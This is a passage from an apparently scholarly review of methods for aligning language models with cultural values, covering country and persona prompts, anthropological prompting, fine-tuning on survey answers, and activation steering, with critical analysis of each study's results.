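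Stereotypes can also affect numerical results, where they are harder to spot. Japan is a useful test because its survey results contradict its reputation for hard work. Only 25% of Japanese respondents included hard work among the most important qualities for children to learn, the lowest share of the 11 countries. The models chose it in 51% of their replies when the prompts were in Japanese and named no country, which is close to their average for all countries. When the prompt named Japan, the share rose to 72% in Japanese and 73% in English. Naming the country therefore moved the models' answers toward the stereotype and further from those of Japanese people.

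Kharchenko and colleagues suggest that models represent cultural differences mainly through English, and English text about Japan includes many descriptions by outsiders. If so, the knowledge that makes English country prompts effective may also make them prone to stereotypes, though the study with 11 languages was not designed to test this explanation.

Models also understate the differences between countries, sometimes more often than they exaggerate them. On ten questions about ethics, including divorce, abortion and homosexuality, these differences were generally a quarter to half as large in the models' answers as in people's. Luther and Brown found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, whose scores varied most between countries, seemed to exaggerate the differences, especially for non-Western countries. A developer who corrected for one of these errors in all cases would make the other worse.

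Reproducing every national average perfectly would still not fully answer the objection, because people in the same country disagree. A Turkish user who accepts homosexuality is in the minority in Turkey, and a prompt that mentions only the country gives the model no information about that user's view.

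## Anthropological and persona prompting

Describing one person in a prompt might avoid some of the stereotypes that naming a country brings out. In persona prompting, researchers tell the model to answer as an individual of a given age, sex, region and education. Anthropological prompting adds a framework for reasoning about that person, based on anthropologists' long fieldwork among the people they study. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) introduced the method and compared it with ordinary persona prompting.

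### Simulating individual respondents

AlKhamissi and colleagues selected 303 World Values Survey respondents from Egypt and 303 from the United States, matching each Egyptian with an American of the same sex, age, social class, education level and marital status. In one prompt, they told the model to imagine being a 46-year-old married man from Fayoum, in Egypt, who has completed higher education and considers himself lower middle class. They also told it that others would read its answer and that it should convince them the answer came from this man.

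The researchers asked four models 30 questions on subjects such as trust, religion, politics and migration, in both English and Arabic. They worded each question four ways, collected five replies to each wording and counted the most common reply as the model's answer. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5, Llama 2, mT0 (trained on a more balanced mix of languages) and AceGPT (Llama 2 with further training in Arabic and English).

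ChatGPT wrote the questions from short descriptions, and some came out garbled. Survey respondents were asked which groups they would not like as neighbours, but in one of ChatGPT's versions the question was whether people of a different race are "not mentioned in your neighborhood". The models therefore did not always answer the same question as the respondents.

The strict score is the share of the model's answers that are identical to the respondents' answers. The lenient score gives partial credit for near misses. Write *y* for the number of the person's option, *ŷ* for the model's and *k* for how many options there are. For a question with ordered options, the lenient score is

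1 − |*ŷ* − *y*| / (*k* − 1).

Suppose the man from Fayoum said that he does not trust people of another religion very much, which is option 3 on a four-point scale from complete trust to none. If three of the model's five replies are option 2, option 2 counts as its answer. The strict score is 0 and the lenient score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

| Model's answer | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|
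| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 (same as the person) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| **Average for random guessing** | **0.25** | **0.67** |

Random guessing averages at least 0.5 on the lenient score when the options are ordered, and exactly 0.5 if the person chose one of the two ends. If the options have no order, or the person answered "don't know", the lenient score equals the strict score.

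To focus on cultural differences, the researchers left out a question for any pair in which the Egyptian and the American gave the same answer. The table shows the lenient score followed by the strict one, as percentages.

| Model | Egypt, in English | Egypt, in Arabic | US, in English | US, in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 / 23.4 | 50.2 / 28.6 | 66.0 / 40.2 | 63.8 / 38.4 |
| AceGPT | 46.2 / 28.8 | 49.5 / 30.6 | 54.6 / 29.9 | 51.1 / 25.5 |
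| Llama 2 | 48.0 / 25.6 | 44.7 / 23.3 | 63.9 / 37.4 | 62.3 / 36.0 |
| mT0 | 45.2 / 28.8 | 46.7 / 27.1 | 53.2 / 28.3 | 57.8 / 34.5 |

On the lenient score, all four models matched Americans better than they matched Egyptians, by 12 points on average. Arabic prompts brought GPT-3.5 and AceGPT closer to the Egyptians but moved Llama 2 further away. mT0's answers matched Americans better in Arabic than in English, which is hard to explain by culture.

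No model could score 100%, because people who share all six traits still disagree. Even so, the Egyptian scores are low, and most are close to what guessing would achieve.

### The anthropological framework

The anthropological prompt begins with a framework in seven parts.

| Part | What the prompt tells the model |
|---|---|
| Emic and etic perspectives | Insiders and outsiders think about a question in different ways |
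| Cultural context | Answers depend on where people come from, where they live, their language and their kinship networks |
| Individual values and personal experience | Both shape how people understand daily life |
| Socioeconomic background | Income, family wealth and class also affect answers |
| Cultural relativism | No culture is better than another |
| Space and time | Age and place matter |
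| Nuance | People respond to the exact phrasing of a question |

The framework contains no information about Egypt, so it can only help a model use what it learned in training. The persona description follows, worded as in the ordinary prompt. With the ordinary prompt, the model must then reply with only the number of an option, while with the anthropological prompt it must first write a paragraph of reasoning based on the framework. For the man from Fayoum, this reasoning might cover how often he meets people of other religions and what his education suggests about his views.

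AlKhamissi and colleagues report results for this prompt only with GPT-3.5, in English, with Egyptian personas. They used one wording of each question instead of four. The table compares the gain with the effect of switching the ordinary prompt to Arabic.

| Prompt to GPT-3.5 as an Egyptian | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| English, ordinary persona prompt (one wording) | 48.3 | 24.4 |
| English, anthropological prompt (one wording) | 51.0 | 28.4 |
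| English, ordinary persona prompt (four wordings) | 47.1 | 23.4 |
| Arabic, ordinary persona prompt (four wordings) | 50.2 | 28.6 |

For this model, the anthropological prompt's framework and reasoning together raised the lenient score by 2.7 points and the strict score by 4.0. Translating the ordinary prompt into Arabic raised them slightly more, by 3.1 and 5.1. The researchers do not report results for the anthropological prompt in Arabic.

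With ordinary persona prompts, the models matched higher-class people better than lower-class people, more educated people better than less educated ones, men better than women, and older people better than younger ones. The anthropological prompt improved GPT-3.5's match with people from underrepresented backgrounds, which made the scores more even across classes and education levels. But only 25 of the 303 personas were lower class, and only seven had a lower education. Seven personas and 30 questions give at most 210 answers, so 12 changed answers would move that group's strict score by almost six points.

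### Persona, framework or reasoning

Both prompts contained the same persona, so the persona cannot explain the gain. Either the framework or the instruction to reason before answering could. Separating their effects would have required one prompt with the persona and an instruction to reason but no framework, and another with the framework but no instruction to reason.

Other studies give some evidence that reasoning matters. Khan and colleagues found that asking for reasons before a rating could shift a model's preferences considerably, even with no anthropology in the prompt. In *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025), the prompt that most consistently improved simulated survey answers asked for step-by-step reasoning, but it also included five worked examples, so reasoning may not account for all of the improvement. Writing a paragraph first may also simply help a model work out what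 the garbled questions in the Egyptian experiment mean.

The anthropological prompt may have raised GPT-3.5's Egyptian score only by making its answers more random. The scores for the two prompts suggest that the researchers again counted only questions on which the Egyptian and the American counterpart disagreed. On such a question with two options, a model that always gives the American's answer scores 0% for Egypt, while random guessing scores 50% on average. Anything that makes a model give the American's answer less often will therefore raise its Egyptian score, even if the model has learned nothing about Egyptians.

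AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that the ordinary prompt had an apparent advantage, because its answer was the most common of five replies, while the anthropological prompt produced only one. Voting helps when the model's usual answer is right, but when that answer is wrong, voting makes the error more consistent, and a single reply is more likely to be right by chance. They could have checked for this by also using the anthropological prompt with American personas, since added randomness should have lowered those scores.

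### Tests with newer models

Later researchers have mostly borrowed parts of the method. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), for example, uses the instruction to convince readers as one of three wordings of a persona prompt, but leaves out the framework.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, used the full anthropological prompt as a baseline for their own training-based method. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 8B had to detect content such as hate speech, threats or spam in five languages, and Qwen 2.5 7B had to judge whether statements about a country's customs were true. The scores are F1 scores from 0 to 100, which combine the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

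| Culture | Detection, no added prompt | Detection, anthropological prompt | Customs, no added prompt | Customs, anthropological prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Bengali | 48.2 | 49.3 | – | – |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 27.6 | 36.1 | 25.0 |
| German | – | – | 30.3 | 20.0 |
| Korean | – | – | 38.3 | 40.0 |
| Spanish | 48.4 | 52.6 | 58.3 | 45.0 |
| Turkish | 44.1 | 57.4 | 47.8 | 27.8 |

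The prompt raised scores on seven of the ten detection tasks but lowered the scores on customs for four of the five countries. A larger model did not make the results more even. With Llama 3.3 70B, the score for offensive language in Arabic rose from 76.9 to 81.8, while the score for threats in Bengali fell from 30.7 to zero, meaning the model correctly flagged no threats. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompting does not help consistently across cultures, and they attribute this to gaps in what the models know.

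Their use of the method differs from the original in ways that could also explain the failures. The persona was always a married, highly educated, upper-middle-class man of 50, and only his nationality changed. With the Chinese version of this persona, Llama 3.1 8B's score for detecting gender bias fell from 16.7 to zero. The detection tasks also told the model to give no explanation, while the anthropological prompt told it to write a paragraph of reasoning, so the model could not follow both. In addition, none of the tasks included questions about values. The results give reason to doubt that the prompt is generally useful, but they do not show whether the gain on survey questions would recur in newer models.

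### Irrelevant details

*Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) argues that research on cultural prompts needs a control like the placebo in a drug trial, where patients may improve for reasons unrelated to the drug. If a model's answers change when a prompt mentions Japan, the cause could be the mention of Japan or just the presence of an extra phrase.

The researchers gave models nine kinds of detail about a person. Four had a clear link to a region: country, personal name, favourite food and terms for relatives. The other five served as placebos: a disease, a hobby, a favourite programming language, a favourite planet and a house number. Each kind had 30 variants, such as sushi or biryani for food and 8 or 44 for the house number. The researchers worded the prompt in five ways and combined these variations with 50 questions from each of four datasets,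 which gave 270,000 replies per model.

Answers to two of the four datasets should depend on culture. One covers etiquette in different regions, and the other tests whether one statement follows from another for people in the United States and in India. The other two datasets contain science questions and clear-cut moral cases, whose answers should not depend on culture. A model that handles cultural details correctly should change its answers most when such a detail accompanies a cultural question. Of the four models, only GPT-4 did so. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 changed their answers about as much for placebos, such as house numbers, as for cultural details.

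AlKhamissi and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 when they reported a gain from anthropological prompting. They measured whether the model's answers came closer to people's, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues measured how much answers changed, so the model's sensitivity to irrelevant text does not disprove the gain. But it does make the lack of a placebo a serious weakness. A suitable placebo would be a framework of the same length on an unrelated subject, such as how to judge a wine, followed by the same request for reasoning.

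The placebo test is imperfect because diseases and hobbies vary somewhat between regions, and the researchers found that some questions in the supposedly neutral datasets were culturally sensitive. The criticism in the published abstract applies only to models that arbitrary details can easily sway, so cultural prompting might still work in more stable ones.

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) supports this more limited conclusion. In the study, models rated texts after either a person's traits or irrelevant information was added to the prompt. The irrelevant information also changed the ratings substantially, sometimes by more than the traits did. But the traits had more systematic effects, while no particular piece of irrelevant information had a distinctive effect. Researchers therefore have to look for a pattern in the changes to distinguish the two, since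 the size of a change is weak evidence on its own.

Pandey, Saha and Choudhury (2026) report in *To Generate or Discriminate?* that producing an answer freely is harder for a model than recognising a suitable one, so a stereotyped reply may understate the model's knowledge of a culture.

### How reliable personas are

The largest early study of persona prompts also found unstable effects. Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, asked 17 models how toxic, hateful or positive a text was, or what position it took. Some prompts described a rater by gender, race, age, education and political affiliation. Adding these descriptions changed up to 80% of a model's answers, but there was no text for which every model changed its answer.

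The descriptions improved accuracy by up to eight percentage points, but part of this gain may not come from the traits. For five of the seven datasets, the researchers did not know the raters' backgrounds and borrowed profiles from another dataset. They also combined the answers for several profiles by majority vote, which can correct errors by itself. On the two datasets with the raters' real traits, which offer a cleaner test, InstructGPT's accuracy in predicting individual ratings rose from 43% to 44% for toxicity and from 34% to 37% for sentiment, and another model gained three and four points. The effects also depended heavily on the model and the prompt's wording.

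Persona prompts have also had mixed results on questions about values, which are a different task from rating a text for toxicity. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) gave two open models up to eight traits of American respondents to the World Values Survey, including religion, income and occupation. Across more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs, adding the traits did not clearly improve the overall match with the respondents' actual answers and often made it worse. Most questions showed little change, while a few questions and some underrepresented groups accounted for much of the distortion. Because all the respondents were American, the study covers differences within one country and does not rule out a benefit from naming the country itself.

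The way a prompt introduces the person also matters. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared prompt formats for 15 demographic groups in five open models. The models portrayed marginalised groups poorly, but an interview format, or a name such as "Ms. Garcia" in place of an explicit ethnic label, reduced stereotyping and improved the match with people's answers. A model with 7 billion parameters did better than one with 70 billion. The prompts for the Egyptian personas used neither an interview format nor names in place of labels.

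Giving a model an occupation to adopt can move its answers on a cultural map, even though occupation has no obvious connection with nationality. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) told five open models to answer as an average person in one of 234 occupations, without naming a country. They asked the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and calculated where each occupation's answers fell on it.

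Most occupations stayed in the part of the map around Protestant Europe and its neighbours, so adding a job did not remove the Western default. Within that area, designers, counsellors and people in education lay far toward self-expression values. Auditors, insurers and security analysts moved toward secular values and the region that includes China and Japan, and pastors moved toward traditional values. The occupations closest to the African-Islamic, Latin American, Orthodox European, and West and South Asian regions came from a narrow set in which soldiers, police officers, prison officers, judges and pastors recurred.

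The study has no survey data by occupation, so these results show what the models associate with a job, not what people in that job believe. ChatGPT compiled the list of occupations. Without placebo details, some of the shifts for individual jobs could be arbitrary, though shifts shared by many related jobs are less likely to be. In persona prompting, a description such as "an Egyptian police officer" contains two cues, nationality and occupation, that can each move the answers toward traditional or survival values. If the model's answers then come closer to those of Egyptians, its associations with the police may be part of the reason.

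## Training and steering models toward one culture's values

A prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned about a society. Fine-tuning the model on survey answers from that society might add to this knowledge. Activation steering changes a model's internal states directly, so it might work on models that respond weakly to prompts, but it adds no knowledge.

### From survey answers to training examples

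The best-known early attempt is by Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024), in *CultureLLM*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 separately for nine cultures, which they defined by language, in five steps:

1. **Choose the questions.** They picked 50 World Values Survey questions on seven topics, including religion, migration, security and ethical norms.
2. **Attach a population's answer.** For the statement that men make better political leaders than women, the correct answer was "disagree" for the English model, which used American data, and "strongly agree" for the Arabic one. Where they used two countries for one language, such as Jordan and Iraq for Arabic, they averaged the answers.
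3. **Enlarge the set.** GPT-4 rephrased each question in five ways, and replacing some words with synonyms gave two versions of each. The answer stayed the same. This makes 50 × 5 × 2 = 500 additional examples per culture.
4. **Fine-tune.** Training one model through OpenAI's service cost about six dollars.
5. **Test on other material.** The models had to detect offensive language, hate speech, spam and similar content in 68,607 texts from 59 datasets.

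The third step depends on the new questions meaning the same as the old ones. A filter removed versions that scored too low on similarity to the original, and a study with 50 people supported the method overall. But one of the paper's own examples changes a statement about making one's parents proud into one about bringing "vanity" to them. A person could easily agree with the first and reject the second, yet the model is trained to give the same answer to both.

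The fine-tuned models scored 8.1% higher than GPT-3.5 on average and did about as well as GPT-4. All the training text was in English, but the benefit carried over to the nine languages of the test texts. Training on translated questions worked less well. The models showed little sign of losing general ability on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

Most of this evidence concerns content detection, not values. Li, Sitaram and colleagues justify using content detection with a psychological theory that people's attitudes are consistent with their behaviour, so a model that has learned a population's attitudes should also judge offensive language as that population does. This reasoning is less plausible for spam. If a model gets better at detecting Turkish spam after learning what Turks think about religion, the improvement probably comes from something other than Turkish values.

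Later variants used language models to write the training data. In *CulturePark* (2024), a model generates conversations between characters from different cultures, which become training examples. In one, characters named Abdul and Lily discuss the wish to make one's parents proud and settle on a balance between family expectations and personal happiness. Zhang and colleagues group CultureSPA, another 2024 method, with CulturePark because both use a model to generate culture-specific data. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) also has models act out social situations, and adds labels for what each speaker intends. Generated conversations are cheap to produce and closer to ordinary speech than a questionnaire is. But a model that defaults to Western values may have Abdul and Lily reach the compromise it would recommend to anyone, and training on that conversation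 would reinforce the default.

### What a model learns from survey answers alone

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the CultureLLM procedure with newer models and ten cultures. For each culture they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of parameters added to a model without changing its original ones. They compared the adapters with a prompt telling the model that it was a chatbot from the relevant country and understood its culture. The table gives average F1 scores for detecting offensive content, from 0 to 100, and the share of unusable replies.

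| Llama 3.1 8B | F1, prompt only | F1, after survey training | Unusable, prompt only | Unusable, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.8 | 27.2 | 20.1% | 14.7% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 30.0 | 28.0 | 21.2% | 10.8% |

Survey training helped the base model, but it also taught the model to answer in the required format, which may explain the improvement. The instruction-tuned model, which is closer to what people use, gave half as many unusable replies after this training, but its score still dropped. On this test, the prompt therefore did slightly better than training on survey answers.

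If the adapters had learned something about each culture, the Korean one should do best on Korean texts and the Turkish one on Turkish texts. To test this, Adilazuarda and colleagues ran every adapter on every culture's texts. Write *M*<sub>ij</sub> for the score of culture *i*'s adapter on culture *j*'s texts. Their measure of distinctiveness divides each adapter's score on its own culture by the best score that any adapter achieved there, and averages the results:

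*D* = (1/*n*) Σ *M*<sub>ii</sub> / max<sub>j</sub> *M*<sub>ji</sub>.

A value of 1 means that no adapter did better on a culture's texts than that culture's own adapter. This does not guarantee that the adapters differ, as three invented cases with two cultures show.

| | Korean adapter: Korean / Turkish texts | Turkish adapter: Korean / Turkish texts | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised adapters | 40 / 20 | 20 / 40 | 1 |
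| Mismatched adapters | 30 / 40 | 40 / 30 | 0.75 |
| Identical adapters | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 | 1 |

A low value is therefore good evidence that the adapters have not specialised, but a high value could mean that they all do the same thing. The researchers also tried adding Wikipedia articles about each culture and NormAd, a collection of social norms illustrated with everyday situations.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
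|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The paper concludes that narrative material consistently makes the models more culturally distinct. Its figures support this only when the survey is combined with NormAd, and the improvement is large only for Llama. The same combination raised Llama's detection score from 29.6 to 40.9 but changed the other two models' scores by less than a point.

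Fine-tuning also affected scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The instruction-tuned Llama scored 45.4 before survey training and 42.8 on average afterwards, though the paper's text describes this as an improvement. The base model's average fell from 35.1 to 33.6, but its scores with individual adapters ranged from 19.7 (Turkish) to 48.7 (Bengali). Survey opinions don't teach academic subjects, so these swings probably reflect how well the model followed the exam's format. Trouble with the format probably also explains Gemma's score of 8.1 after training on NormAd alone.

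### Training data made for the task

Zhang and colleagues blame the weak results on the mismatch between questions about values and the tasks that a company actually needs a model to do. Their method, CultureManager, creates examples in the format of the task:

1. GPT-4o reads a few unlabelled examples of a task, such as spotting gender bias in Chinese, and writes web searches about relevant parts of the culture.
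2. A search program retrieves and summarises pages.
3. GPT-4o turns the summaries into labelled training examples, about 1,000 per culture.
4. The researchers train one adapter per culture.
5. When a new text arrives, the model guesses which culture it belongs to and applies that adapter. It guessed correctly more than 95% of the time on most tasks.

They compared this with the anthropological prompt and with training on survey answers, using the same detection tasks and questions about customs as before. The next table shows each method's F1 score for each kind of task, averaged over five cultures.

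| Method | Detecting harmful content or spam | Judging statements about customs |
|---|---|---|
| No added prompt or training | 40.3 | 42.2 |
| Anthropological prompt | 48.7 | 31.6 |
| 50 survey questions, one culture | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| Survey questions with paraphrases, one culture | 47.9 | 53.1 |
| Survey questions with paraphrases, all five cultures | 50.2 | 54.0 |
| CultureManager | 54.9 | 60.0 |

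Paraphrasing the survey questions improved both averages, but the prompt still did as well on detection as training on one culture's answers. It did much worse on customs than any kind of training. CultureManager had the highest average on both.

The row for all five cultures casts doubt on whether survey training works by teaching a culture's values. If a model improved on Turkish texts because it had learned Turkish values, adding Chinese and Spanish respondents' answers should not help, yet the combined training did slightly better on average. Each example is labeled to show whose answer it is, so the model might still learn each culture's values separately. A simpler explanation could also account for the result: more practice at short, fixed-format answers improves scores on tests that require them.

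A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, had less room to improve in Arabic, but not in Bengali. Unmodified, it averaged 65.1 on the two Arabic detection tasks, compared with 67.2 with the anthropological prompt and 67.6 with CultureManager. Training on paraphrased survey questions lowered the score to 62.8. On the two Bengali tasks, the score rose from 33.0 to 41.5 with survey training and to 50.7 with CultureManager.

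People have little control over what models learn from CultureManager. The search engine selects the pages, GPT-4o infers claims about a culture from them, and nobody checks the examples individually. One published example for Germany labels as true the statement that workers there strictly follow rules and regulations. Many Germans might agree, but it is also the stereotype a foreigner would be most likely to repeat.

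### Correcting one group's answers

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, September 2026) tested training with a values question that the models had not been trained on. The researchers defined 63 kinds of people by sex, age, education and country (the United States, Slovakia or China). They asked each model, 100 times as each kind of person, to rate how important God is in that person's life from 1 to 10.

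They measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which, unlike the Jensen-Shannon distance, takes the order of the options into account. Write *F*<sub>P</sub>(*k*) for the share of people who answer *k* or lower and *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*k*) for the model's share. On a ten-point scale, the distance is

*W* = (1/9) Σ |*F*<sub>P</sub>(*k*) − *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*k*)|, summed over *k* from 1 to 9.

If everyone in a group answers 10, a model that always answers 9 is at a distance of 0.11, and one that always answers 1 is at a distance of 1.

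For each of two models, the researchers identified the five groups whose answers it matched worst. These were all American for Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, and all Chinese for Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model. Qwen matched the Chinese groups poorly because it usually answered 7 or 8, whereas 52% of Chinese respondents answered 1. The researchers then trained each model on its five groups' most common answers to non-religious survey questions (1,180 examples for Bielik and 1,003 for Qwen) and asked about God again. The descriptions stayed in the prompt, so the experiment compares persona prompting alone with persona prompting plus training. A negative number in the table means the model moved closer to people's answers.

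| Groups | Bielik, trained on American answers | Qwen, trained on Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|
| The five used in training | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Bielik improved for all five target groups, and Czolgowski and Iyasele take this as a sign that it learned cultural patterns that apply beyond the training questions. The results for other groups suggest a cruder effect, because training raised Bielik's answers for almost everyone. That made the answers more accurate for Americans and Slovaks, many of whom consider God important, and less accurate for the Chinese. The five groups it did worst on after training were all older Chinese people. The average over all groups outside the training set showed no significant harm, because the Slovak gains offset much of the Chinese losses.

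Qwen's results are harder to explain as cultural learning. Although it was trained on answers from a largely secular population, its answers about God moved up for four of its five target groups. The researchers suspect that Qwen's small size and earlier preference tuning prevented it from learning the intended pattern. Both models may also have picked up a tendency from the training format, such as choosing higher numbers. A test with several held-out questions, including some that the target group tends to answer with low numbers, would help separate such a tendency from knowledge of the group.

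Training on the most common answer also discards disagreement within the group. Among Americans, 39% gave God the maximum rating of 10, and the other answers were spread over the rest of the scale. A model trained on one correct answer per question cannot learn that spread, even if the survey recorded it.

### A survey and dataset for Sri Lanka

The World Values Survey was designed for comparing countries, so it may leave out values that matter in a particular country. Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (*LKValues*, 2026) ran their own survey in Sri Lanka instead. They combined questions from international surveys with local topics suggested partly by language models, and 205 people answered online in Sinhala, Tamil or English. The researchers kept the 40 of 51 candidate values that more than half of respondents endorsed.

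GPT-5-Mini then matched 46,717 Sri Lankan news items to these values and turned them into about 150,000 short situations, each with an explanation of how it supports a value. Google Translate produced the Sinhala versions. The researchers trained three base models on 120,000 of these examples mixed with 50,000 general instructions in Sinhala. They then tested the models in a different format, with 1,000 items. For each item, the models had to decide which of two statements was justifiable, or whether both or neither were. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after training.

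| Model | English | Sinhala | Unusable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, all parameters trained | 0.73 → 0.93 | 0.49 → 0.80 | 18.2% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, adapter | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.84 | 18.2% → 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, adapter | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.56 → 0.74 | 13.8% → 1.2% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, adapter | 0.81 → 0.73 | 0.66 → 0.41 | 0.1% → 0.1% |

Part of the improvement again comes from models giving more usable replies. If unusable replies count as wrong, Qwen3.5-9B was right in about 75% of its usable replies before training (0.645 / 0.8625) and about 74% afterwards, so its whole gain could come from better formatting. By the same calculation, the smaller Qwen model with all its parameters trained rose from about 75% to 86%, so formatting doesn't fully explain its gain. The general Sinhala instructions may also have contributed, but isolating their effect would require a model trained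 on them alone.

A gain in one format may not carry over to another. After training, Aya wrote the best English explanations of how a situation relates to a value but became much worse at choosing between statements. Muthugala and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two tasks and to training settings that did not suit the model. They leave it to later work to measure any harm to general instruction-following.

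It is also unclear how much of the test is specific to Sri Lanka. The 40 values include health, generosity, responsibility and determination, which most societies endorse, and the researchers acknowledge the overlap. Asking the models to judge by universal values instead of Sri Lankan ones made less difference than changing the language. Gemma 4 31B, a larger general model without this training, answered 95% of the items correctly in both languages, well above the score of any model trained on the Sri Lankan data.

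The project is more open than most about who chose its values, but its 205 volunteers are a small sample of nearly 22 million people, and some ethnic and religious groups had few respondents. The majority rule favours values that few people dispute and excludes those that matter greatly to a minority, which is a serious omission in a country that went through a long civil war. Tamil speakers took part in the survey, but neither the training examples nor the test includes Tamil. Every explanation supports its value, so the training examples never show two of the 40 values in conflict.

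### Steering along the two axes of the cultural map

Activation steering does not change a model's parameters. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) used it to move three small models toward Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam on the Inglehart-Welzel map.

They began with the ten survey questions behind the map. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned these into dilemmas set in families, workplaces and legal disputes, and the researchers kept 600. The question about the importance of religion, for instance, became a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, which the model must support or oppose. To measure a model's position, they compared the scores that it gives to the letters of the two options before writing anything. If *z*<sup>+</sup> is the score for the secular or self-expressive option and *z*<sup>−</sup>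 the score for the other, the model's preference is

*P* = e<sup>*z*<sup>+</sup></sup> / (e<sup>*z*<sup>+</sup></sup> + e<sup>*z*<sup>−</sup></sup>).

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give *P* = 0.73. The steering then works as follows:

1. The researchers run the model on a dilemma followed by the secular option, and again on the same dilemma followed by the traditional one. They record the internal vector at a given layer each time.
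2. They average the differences between the two vectors over the training dilemmas, as Xu and colleagues did for moral concepts, to get a steering vector *v*. Because each pair shares a dilemma, *v* mainly reflects the choice. They do the same for survival versus self-expression.
3. They test each layer and keep the four where adding *v* changes the model's choices most reliably.
4. When the model faces a new dilemma, they replace its internal vector *h* at those layers with *h* + *αv*. A positive *α* pushes toward secular values and a negative one toward traditional values.
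5. For each country, they pick the *α* that brings the model closest to the country's position on the map.

The first three steps don't involve any country, so the vector contains no information about India or Denmark. A country enters only as a target position, which comes from survey averages. The method therefore depends on the survey's respondents as much as CultureLLM does, but it reduces their answers to two numbers.

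Steering moved the models, but raising *α* above about 0.5 or 0.6 had no further effect. The main obstacle was that the two axes moved together. Dang and colleagues measured this with the entanglement ratio, which is movement along the untargeted axis divided by movement along the targeted one. It was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen, so pushing Qwen one point toward secular values also pushed it about 0.8 points toward self-expression. This would make it hard to steer a model toward the values of a country that is secular but puts security first.

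The researchers point out that the two axes are also correlated among real countries (*r* = 0.47), so the models may have learned a genuine pattern. But the link appears stronger in the models. If both axes have about the same spread, a real country one point more secular than another would on average be only about half a point higher on self-expression. Some countries also don't fit the pattern, and steering is supposed to be able to match those too.

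The study compared steering with prompting on the same 300 test dilemmas. One prompt told the model only that it lived in a given country, and a more detailed one described that country's typical answers to the survey questions. The detailed prompt worked better than the short one, but neither brought Llama significantly closer to the four countries. Combining the detailed prompt with steering gave the smallest average distance for all three models and reduced the entanglement ratio, most for Llama (from 0.72 to 0.53).

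These comparisons favour the methods in two ways. The detailed prompt gives the model the survey answers on which the target position is based, and the training and test dilemmas come from the same ten questions. A model could match India's position in new dilemmas about religion and authority without giving more suitable advice about caring for parents. Measuring the map distance also requires converting a probability into a survey answer, but an 80% chance of choosing the secular option is not equivalent to a particular rating of God's importance.

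The dilemmas have only partly been shown to measure what the survey measures. Dang and colleagues gave both versions to 65 people in Vietnam, and people's direct answers significantly predicted their choices in the dilemmas for six of the ten questions. All the dilemmas were in English with two options, so the experiment provides little evidence about other languages or free text. But Xu and colleagues' vector for harmfulness worked across languages, which makes it plausible that a vector for values would too.

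General ability fell moderately, according to a test on 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU exam. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | No change | Detailed prompt | Steering | Prompt and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.585 | 0.598 | 0.561 | 0.575 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.734 | 0.719 | 0.707 | 0.700 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.608 | 0.562 | 0.564 | 0.536 |

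For Gemma, the prompt alone lowered accuracy as much as steering did. The loss may therefore come partly from asking a model to play a role during an exam. A developer could avoid this by turning off both the prompt and the steering for factual questions.

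## Coherent values, and whether they should vary by language

A model whose answers depend on the language of the question may have no value system at all. If it does have one, there are reasons to keep it the same in every language. Researchers who steer a model toward the values of India or Denmark assume that it has values to change and that changing them would be an improvement, but neither assumption is obviously true.

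### From choices to a utility function

The main case for coherent values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which outcome they would prefer. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, so the result for each pair is a probability, not a single choice.

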